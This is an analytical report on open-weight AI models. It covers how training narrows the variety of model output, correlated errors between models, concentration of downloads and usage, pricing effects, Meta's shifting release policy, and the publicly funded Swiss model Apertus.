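The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of ideas in a model's answers, as a percentage of the variety in the pretrained base, averaged over 15 tasks.

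| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Distillation from two teachers seems to have reduced variety the most. Broader data restored to Instruct some of the variety Think had lost, but preference training then removed much of it. On questions about contested values, where variety matters most for LeCun's argument, Think lost 78% of its variety. The trained models' ideas narrowed more than their vocabulary, and they often used more varied words to make the same point.

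Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which accounted for more than half of the drop on one set of programming tasks. In creative writing, a language model judge rated Think's and Instruct's stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. A developer who wants a good assistant therefore has a reason to accept the loss of variety.

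Jiang and colleagues found a possible reason why preference training narrows answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with scores from the programs that developers use during training. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were about equally good. Such a program may give one of several equally popular answers a higher score, and training would then push the model towards that answer every time.

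Distillation could also explain why different companies' models resemble one another, since models trained on the same model's outputs will tend to produce similar text. Jiang and colleagues suggest this but could not check it, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Olmo's training data is public, and it shows that even a model with open weights, code and data was trained partly on outputs from OpenAI's closed models. Olmo is legally and technically independent of the large companies, but its style is less clearly so.

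### Shared mistakes

Similarity can also cause harm when models make the same mistake, because someone who checks an answer with a second model will have the error confirmed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this with multiple-choice tests. On one collection of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

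In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 events. Their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they always erred together. Some of the forecasts may have been easy because the models had already seen the outcomes in training.

If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r, a standard formula treats the group as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.588 for copies of a Llama model, so ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.588), or about 1.6. The figure for the study's main group of ten identical forecasters was about 1.4, and together they were no more accurate than one alone. The three companies' models have a correlation of 0.78, for which the formula gives about 1.2 independent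 forecasters. Buying from all three suppliers would protect a business if one of them shut down, but would do little to protect it from bad forecasts.

### How the baseline changes the result

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If every question is equally difficult, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance on the other half. Each still scores 80% overall, but they agree on 76% of questions, even though neither model influenced the other.

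In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this reasoning to the two collections of tests used in the correlated-errors study. Once they accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

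Their second experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers can tell that a question is hard only because many models get it wrong. If all the models come from one company, the questions they all miss look hard, and the test attributes their shared errors to difficulty rather than similarity. This kind of test can therefore miss a monoculture. OpenAI's models looked almost independent when the researchers analysed them alone, but became visibly similar as other companies' models joined the comparison.

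Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right for 72 prominent models. The evidence was clearer for 451 mostly open-weight models from Hugging Face. These fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, so some monoculture remained among them. The method applies to questions with right answers. Nobody has yet developed a suitable version for metaphors or political opinions, where human answers are still the most useful comparison.

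### Models that learn from models

Similar output could become a bigger problem as AI text fills the web and developers train new models on it. Researchers call the possible result knowledge collapse, a decline towards a narrow and perhaps inaccurate set of ideas. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several models reduces this risk. They divided a fixed amount of training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models.

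1. All the models began as identical copies of one small pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on its own equal share of a set of Wikipedia articles.
2. Each model read passages from its share and wrote a continuation of each one.
3. The researchers pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, then divided it equally among them as their next training text.
4. They tested each model on real Wikipedia text it had not seen, measuring how well it predicted the words.
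5. They repeated the process for ten rounds.

A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it was trained on all the text rather than a share of it, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 began badly and improved. Four models gave the best average over ten rounds, and the best number rose to 16 with a larger model and the same amount of text. Adding 10% real text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap between it and the groups, but hardly changed the best number of models.

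Hodel and West's explanation is that a model can learn little from its own writing but may learn something new from another model's. They measured the variety of models with the same exp(entropy) formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for ideas, although with equal shares the result equals the number of models.

The experiment is encouraging for open models, because adaptations of a single base differed enough to slow the decline. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers made them different by giving each one separate text, whereas real developers mostly collect the same web pages. The test also measured how well models predicted Wikipedia, which is only indirectly related to the range of ideas in a culture. The experiment supports LeCun's plan to have countries contribute their own material more than it supports releasing weights in general.

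### What happens to people's writing

Several experiments summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, suggest that people often don't add enough of their own ideas to offset the repetitiveness of AI models. Doshi and Hauser found that people with access to AI ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Padmakumar and He found the same loss of variety in argumentative essays written with an AI model. In a brainstorming study by Anderson and colleagues, people felt more productive with AI, but their ideas as a group were more similar.

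Each of these writers acted reasonably and got a better story or more ideas. The loss of variety was visible only to someone who compared the whole group's work. Individuals therefore have little reason to avoid the problem, and it could persist in a competitive market where everyone chooses freely.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help reduced the variety of people's metaphors mainly when it supplied the ideas. When people thought of the ideas themselves and used AI later, the group kept most of its variety. People writing in English as a second language produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers, and an even more varied set when they worked with the AI in their own language. An assistant that is good in many languages may therefore help preserve variety, even though Davey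 and colleagues found that fluent models repeat themselves more.

AI assistance could change writers' opinions and cultural styles as well as make their work less novel. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI assistance moved writers towards the model's opinions and culturally distinctive writing towards styles the model knew better. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which writers lose their own styles only if the pressure to sound like the shared AI is strong. How far this goes may therefore depend on schools, editors and employers.

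### Prompting for variety

One remedy is to ask for more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings in most measurements, and the poet instruction more than tripled one measure of spread. Among the answers that the researchers' labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

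The improvement in ideas is less certain. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good. Making a model worse can easily make its output more varied, as the gibberish in the multilingual study shows.

Prompting takes little effort, and it works on closed models, which all 15 of these were. A company could add such an instruction to its system prompt without releasing any weights. But most users will not write one themselves, and a company has little reason to add one for them if customers prefer the familiar answer.

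### What people can do with open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can change it in ways that a prompt cannot. A publisher could fine-tune a model on its own archive, much as artists have added styles to open image models with small add-on files called adapters. Fortier and colleagues' sandwich experiment suggests that a few examples of an unfamiliar idea will not be enough, but they changed only single examples in a small dataset, and a large body of distinctive writing might work much better. A publisher can also avoid much of the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues measured by starting from a pretrained version, if the developer has released one, but it would then have to turn that version into a useful assistant.

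All of this takes effort from someone who wants the model to be different. Most developers who adapt an open model want it to be better at coding or customer service, and have no reason to spend money making its metaphors more unusual. The 23 models that Davey and colleagues studied show what open models produce when nobody makes variety a goal.

Open weights are more obviously useful to researchers studying the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues could check whether a small change in the wording of their request mattered on only 13 of their 15 closed models, because the providers had already withdrawn the other two. Such withdrawals are common. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that 47.8% of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.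 By June 2026, a third of the papers that used these companies' models relied on at least one that its owner had shut down, so nobody could fully repeat their experiments.

Open-weight models avoid this problem, and 53.6% of the papers since 2023 used at least one. But researchers' choices of open-weight models were also concentrated, with Meta's appearing in about two thirds of the papers that used such models.

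## Downloads on Hugging Face: who holds influence among open models

Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models, which hosts about two million of them. Its download records are the fullest evidence of which developers have influence among open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Three American companies dominated at first, then lost ground to thousands of smaller developers. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time in models from Chinese companies.

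### How the study counted downloads

Automated systems make many downloads, so Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For most comparisons they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model was created, since better models are usually available by then. The 851,000 models were fewer than half of those on the site but accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

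Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team could use internal records that outsiders cannot see. It also paid people to look up how developers had made 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

The study covers every kind of model, and models that generate text accounted for only 22% of downloads among the popular ones. Models that turn text into numbers, for uses such as search, accounted for a third, and image generators for 19%. An individual developer known as Bingsu had 5.3% of all downloads, more than Meta's 4.6%, largely because of a small model that finds faces in pictures. A large share of downloads is therefore weak evidence of influence over what people read.

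### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four developers have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. Squaring gives the largest firms most of the weight. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, about 3.3 here.

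### From Google to Qwen

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the hundred largest developers had more than 90%. Most of the popular models were small ones for analysing text, such as Google's BERT. In 2021 the index was apparently about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. The paper lists these two values in the opposite order, probably by mistake, since the index for developers could hardly reach 0.6 when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had at most 60% of downloads.

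Downloads became less concentrated after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 and thousands of people began publishing their own adaptations of it. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Companies' share fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

The third period began in late 2024. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had about 14%. The index began to rise again for models, developers and countries. But 14% is far below the share the three American companies once had, so downloads of open models were much less concentrated in 2025 than in 2021.

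In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) found much more concentration because they tracked only about 1,500 leading language models. By March 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That share alone puts the index at 0.69² or more, which is at least about 0.48 and about as concentrated as a market of two equal firms.

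The 69% probably overstates Qwen's usual share a little, since Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but the share had been at least 40% since May 2025. The figure depends more on which models are counted. Across all of Hugging Face, only about 2.5% of models build on Qwen, though no other family has more, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Lambert and Brand is more useful to readers concerned about assistants, because it excludes image tools and text classifiers.

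Much of Qwen's lead in downloads comes from very small models. In February 2026, six of them had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Small models cost less to run, so people use them more, but automated tests also load them more often. Lambert and Brand's recent figures include every request for a file, while Longpre and colleagues applied a daily limit per user.

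### Intermediaries and credit for derivatives

Many people download an open model from somebody other than its developer. The largest models need expensive machines, so intermediaries compress them by quantisation, convert them to formats that suit particular programs, or fine-tune them. Three of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had more than 22% of the downloads of recent models in Longpre and colleagues' study. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek or Qwen.

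Intermediaries decide which models are easy to run on an ordinary computer and how much precision to give up in compressing them. These decisions can change a model's answers, as when a quantised copy of R1 1776 went back to refusing questions about China. But when an intermediary only compresses a model, its downloads mostly spread the original developer's choices.

For some analyses, the researchers therefore credited a derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the developer with a share of 0.3 only compresses the leader's model. The leader's share becomes 0.7, and the index rises from 0.30 to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The downloads are the same, but the market now looks more concentrated than one split equally between two firms.

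Longpre and colleagues do not publish the two methods side by side, but their chart of developers' shares over time credits base models and still shows the shift from the three American companies to developers outside the top 20. Counting repackaged copies as independent work therefore does not fully explain the shift. The chart may overstate it, though, because the researchers traced the origins of only the 2,875 popular models. If a less popular model is an unrecorded copy of Llama, the chart credits its downloads to whoever copied it.

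The table of leading countries and developers seems to credit downloads to whoever published the file, which makes the Chinese share look smaller than it is. For example, the study classifies lmstudio-community as an international group, but the group repackages other developers' models, many of which were probably Chinese.

### Training data

Developers of popular models have also become less open about their training data. Models whose developers named their training data and made it public received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. That year, models without this disclosure overtook open-source models for the first time.

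The labelling rules make the size of the fall uncertain. Longpre and colleagues' assistants judged a derivative model only by the data used to adapt it. They labelled a compressed copy of BERT "Not disclosed" if its creator mentioned no new data, although BERT's own data is public. Quantised models went from almost none of the downloads in 2022 to 12% in 2025, so this rule probably exaggerated the fall. But the same rule also makes the field look more open than it is, because it counts a Llama model fine-tuned on a public dataset as disclosed even though Meta keeps Llama's original data secret.

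Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026. None included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* pointed out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative has approved. Users of those models have broad legal freedom to run and change them but cannot rebuild them.

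Fully open-source models exist, but few people choose them. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo, had 14.8 million downloads by late March 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February alone.

Without the data, outsiders can still retrain a model, as Perplexity did with R1, but they cannot look up what its developer left out.

### Who uses open models in 2026

Companies that route developers' requests to many models can measure use more directly than download counts can. One of them, OpenRouter, handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of its tokens in the first week of that period and 78% in the week of 23 November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). At a similar service run by Vercel, open-weight models first processed more than half of tokens in August, when their share was 56%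 (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

People don't read most of this traffic. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21% of the requests. They resend earlier instructions and files at every step, and in October this kind of input made up 99% of their tokens. Closed models also kept nearly three-quarters of customers' spending, so their tokens cost roughly ten times as much as those of open models on average.

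OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most are software developers who want to be able to switch models, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT and the Gemini app. Open models had a much smaller share in Menlo Ventures' survey of US businesses. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, whom Longpre and colleagues cite, put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue in 2025.

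OpenRouter also misses much open-model use. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, said in November that it processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. OpenRouter's total for all models was about 36 trillion a day late that month. If the Fireworks figure is right, businesses use adapted models heavily, which is encouraging for LeCun's plan. But the figure comes from a company promoting its service, and Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

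Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But 51% of those using open models had put them into finished products, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was wider at large companies, where the figures were 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones.

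The survey counts a hobbyist and a bank's engineer equally and doesn't measure how much they used each model. It is more useful for understanding what limits the adoption of open models. High computing costs were the most common complaint, at 27%, followed by security and compliance, maintenance, and difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

These measures also disagree about which developer leads.

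| Measure | Leader | Leader's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all kinds of models under a year old, August 2025 | lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Longpre and colleagues |
| New derivatives of leading language models, February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of language models with over 250 billion weights | DeepSeek | 47% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, year to November 2026 | DeepSeek | 46% | 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) |
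| US business spending on open models, 2026 | Moonshot | 61% | Menlo Ventures |

Every leading organization by downloads is Chinese except lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. Qwen's small models are popular with people who want to adapt a model, while developers mostly use DeepSeek's large models unmodified. A government that wanted to reduce dependence on one supplier would need to know whether it was worried about models people adapt or models they use unmodified.

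### Computing power, tools and distribution

Some critics think counting models overlooks more important sources of power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that "open" AI leaves most power with large technology companies, which own much of the computing power, make many of the tools developers depend on and control many of the products through which models reach the public.

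*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Widder co-wrote, makes a similar argument using the example of PyTorch, a programming toolkit that originated at Meta and that many researchers use to build models. Whoever runs such a toolkit can make some designs and methods easier than others, and so can influence research even when every model is free. The paper also warns that a company can release a model selectively, let volunteers improve it, and use their work to strengthen its own position.

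Much of the evidence supports this. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* explains that Nvidia and Alibaba can profit when people run free models, because Nvidia sells hardware and Alibaba sells cloud services. Respondents to the developer survey complained most about computing costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that open models put pressure mainly on the model itself, which is only one part of what AI companies sell. The companies can still compete on distribution, private data and customer relationships.

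Users of open models also depend on Hugging Face, a single company. If it removed a model or changed its rules, most of them would notice. Anyone with a copy of a removed model could still publish it elsewhere, but it would be harder to find.

The objection applies less to the companies that run the models. OpenRouter's list of hosts grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and several often compete to serve the same open model. A closed model's owner can limit customers to one or two providers. Some hosts of open models may rent machines from the same large cloud companies, but a customer who dislikes one host's prices or filters can still move to another.

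*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts and found that the same model could differ sharply in quality from host to host. One host's version was nearly normal on factual questions but very poor at multi-step reasoning. Expensive hosts were faster, but their answers were not reliably better.

### Whether open models restrain prices

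Defenders of open models can reply that a credible alternative helps even people who never use it. Suppose an open model costs $1 per million tokens, a closed rival's better answers are worth $3 more to a customer, and switching would cost the equivalent of another $1. The closed company can charge up to $5 before that customer leaves. A cheaper or better open model lowers this limit, and if the company charges everyone the same price, all its customers benefit. The risk of losing customers could also discourage a company from imposing unpopular terms.

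The threat is credible to many developers, since half of those in the survey already use both kinds of model. Prices have also fallen quickly. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter dropped from $0.88 to $0.14 between January and November 2026. But OpenRouter's own estimate of the causes, which 凤凰网 reported, suggests that little of this came from closed companies cutting their prices:

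- Reuse of stored input, which costs less than new input, accounted for 33% of the fall.
- Customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28%.
- A rise in the proportion of input, which costs less than output, accounted for 16%.
- New models with lower launch prices accounted for about 3%.

Open models clearly saved money for customers who switched. The reply also depends on open models having made closed ones cheaper, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed companies cut prices after each major open release, and that the concentration index for the market in running models fell from 0.46 to 0.21, equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized firms to about five. But when prices are already falling, some cuts will follow any release by coincidence.

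Other price data show little reaction by closed companies. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the listed prices of 421 models every day for 90 days from late August. Of 732 price changes, 97% were to open-weight models, and only 6% of closed models changed price. Closed companies often launch a cheaper model and leave the old one's price alone, so this test would miss some of their response. But launches accounted for very little of the overall fall in prices on OpenRouter.

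*Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a computer-run analysis of 358 models, found that closed models typically cost 5.6 times as much as open ones. Menlo's survey figures give almost the same ratio. The analysis found no measurable change in the gap since 2023, but its margin of error is so wide that the gap could have been shrinking by about 23% a year or growing by 86%. The comparison also does not account for differences in quality, which could justify some of the higher price.

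An earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, *State of AI* (2026), helps explain why closed companies can keep charging more. Large price differences shifted surprisingly little use between models. Customers paid for closed models when the work was important and used open ones for large amounts of cheaper work. In terms of the earlier example, the extra quality is still worth several dollars to many of them, so the limit on what closed companies can charge is high.

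None of these sources covers the private contracts of large businesses, where a customer could use an open model to bargain for a discount. Open models may restrain prices most in these contracts, but the prices are secret. We also can't observe what closed companies would have charged without open models.

Prices for open models can rise too. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, the first such increase by an open-model developer that Mozilla recorded. Its customers could look for another company to run the same weights, whereas customers of a closed model would have to change models. Open weights therefore give customers some protection against price increases by the model's developer, even if they do little to lower a rival's prices.

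Price competition protects people less against the influence LeCun worries about, because a slant is harder to notice than a price increase. Most people also use assistants such as Gemini for free, so a cheaper model gives them no reason to switch.

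## Llama and Apertus: whether the supply of open models can be relied on

Anyone who builds on an open model depends on somebody else paying to train the next one. Hosts compete to run models like Qwen and Kimi, but the developers bear the cost of training and can stop publishing weights at any time. Meta, which did more than any other American company to make open models popular, launched its best model as a closed one in April 2026, then partly reversed that decision within months. Apertus, a Swiss model built with public money, is an attempt to create a supplier that does not need to make a profit.

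### Meta's Llama models

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023. The company's leaders argued every week over whether to release the second version openly, according to LeCun's account in French Tech Journal. LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, pressed for open release until Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

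Llama 2 was not open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative objected in July 2023 to Meta's restrictions on how people could use it, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* noted. Any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a licence, and nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a rival language model. The first rule affected only a few companies, but they were the ones most able to compete with Meta.

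In a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would spread AI's benefits more widely. Doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to weaken its rivals by giving away a powerful model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). Meta may have had both motives, but the commercial one probably matters more for predicting whether it will keep releasing models.

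### Why a company gives a model away

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. A company that sells one gains when the other becomes cheap, even if it has to give the other away. Meta sells advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. AI tools give people more to do on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta benefits if AI is cheap and no competitor controls it. Zuckerberg's main example of such control was Apple, whose rules limit what Meta's apps can do on an iPhone.

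Google followed similar reasoning with Android. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who wrote in 2011 that Google did not plan to profit directly from Android. The company gave the system away so that no other company could come between its search engine and the public.

Meta would have paid to train a model even without releasing it, because it needed one for its own apps. The additional cost of releasing Llama was mostly the sales Meta gave up and the help it gave competitors. Zuckerberg said that release did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling AI was not its business.

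That reasoning could stop applying if training became so expensive that the company needed the model to earn money directly, or if the company started selling access to it. In the second case, any host that downloaded the weights could offer customers the same model at a lower price.

Both conditions had changed by 2026. Interconnects argues that a company can hardly justify giving models away to support its other products when competing well costs billions of dollars. Meta paid $14.3 billion just for its stake in the data company Scale AI, in a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang to run its new AI unit. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that people who wanted more computing power for their AI would bid for it in an auction. If that business grows, the weights will be worth more to Meta if it keeps them secret.

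According to Interconnects, Nvidia is the only company with an obviously good reason to keep releasing open models, because it sells chips. Interconnects describes most other open releases as acts of "hope, principle, or generosity".

### The closed Muse Spark and Meta's partial return

Meta showed signs of retreating from open models before 2026. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that very powerful AI would bring new safety risks and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened (Fortune, 2025). On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence unit, and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. The Llama models had by then met a middling reception, and Zuckerberg promised on the day of the launch that the Muse family would also include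 open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta resumed open releases that summer. The table shows what it has opened and what it has kept since April.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
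| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch, with no decision announced on opening it |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Open weights, with limits on commercial use |
| October | Muse Wonder | Closed |

Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop, and Meta distilled it from its larger closed model. It is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use and change the model commercially. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed this licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

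Muse Spark Open is far more capable, but its terms are less generous. Meta's licence lets "many developers" use it for free, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That wording implies that others must pay or ask. Meta also gave the model extra safety training before release. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory, enough for its 816 billion weights at one byte each. Few households will own that equipment.

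Muse Spark Open is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had launched as a closed model about ten weeks earlier. Meta has made no firm commitment to open later models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the company would not say whether it would open version 1.3. She also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they are among the most capable, so opening a frontier model would not free Meta from those duties. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said Meta was keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons.

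Meta may therefore be forming a pattern of selling its best model and releasing an older one openly, though two large releases are too few to be sure. This pattern would suit most people who adapt models, since they can wait ten weeks, but Meta could lengthen the delay at any time.

Zuckerberg has also promised that an independent board will approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and check that releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This gives outsiders a way to stop a release but not to require one.

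Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta returned to open models to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument against rivals that keep their models closed. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, saw the return as a way of getting Meta's AI onto computers that Meta does not control. These motives might not last if Meta took the lead, because a company that is behind loses fewer sales by opening its model, and gains more attention, than one that is ahead.

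### What users keep when a supplier stops

Llama's weights remained usable when Meta launched Muse Spark, but a model whose weights stay the same falls behind newer ones. In April 2026 Muse Spark scored 52 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, and the leading models scored 57. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that Meta had released only a year before, scored 18, according to WaveSpeed. A council that uses Llama to sort letters may not care about the difference, but a company selling a coding assistant built on it would lose customers. An old model also lacks information about events after its training, unless somebody supplies it through search or further training.

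Users of a discontinued model can switch to another developer's. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* counts six large companies in three countries that release competitive open-weight models, and argues that Meta's departure did little damage because the other five carried on. It reports that most of them use permissive licences. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, written before Meta's return, was more pessimistic. Alibaba had begun to keep some models for its own paid service, and Moonshot had added a condition to the Kimi K2.6 licence requiring any business with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in its product. DeepSeek, however, had made its terms more generous.

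These accounts differ mainly because AI Central looks at the models companies released, while Alderson pays more attention to what they held back. Alderson's concern is harder to dismiss because all six companies are businesses facing the same rising costs. If one leaves, the others can replace it, but a cost increase could drive out several at once. For many users the replacement would also be Chinese, which would not satisfy a government trying to avoid dependence on either superpower.

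### Apertus, a public supplier

Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Swiss taxpayers fund all three. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

The team trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using 4,096 Nvidia processors for the larger model. The training text contained about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. It included Swiss German and Romansh, a language with tens of thousands of speakers.

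A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released for free in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on slightly more text than Apertus. The same rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times as many as Switzerland used for Apertus more than a year later.

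The Swiss team released much more than Meta did. According to The Decoder, it published everything it produced during development, including its data preparation methods, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. It also honoured websites' requests to be left out of the training data, removed personal information and tried to keep the model from memorising text. If Switzerland ever stopped funding Apertus, another institution could continue from a saved copy, knowing everything that went into it, which nobody could do with Muse Spark Open.

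On 24 July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which adds image and sound processing and is better at reasoning, following instructions and using tools. The team had also recently introduced 16 smaller models for cheaper machines. The developers plan regular updates, but public budgets can change too, and the first major update took more than ten months.

### How Apertus compares and who uses it

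The project's website describes Apertus as competitive with the best open models of the same size. This claim is limited because the leading models are much larger, and Muse Spark Open has nearly 12 times as many weights as the bigger Apertus. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement of Apertus 1.5 by CSCS (2026), "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies."

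CSCS names several users of the first version:

- The canton of Ticino runs a translation service on it, so that officials can translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company.
- Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs it on local machines to prepare political news for a daily newsletter. Its journalists also use it to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament and find politicians who have contradicted themselves.
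- EPFL researchers used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical language models.

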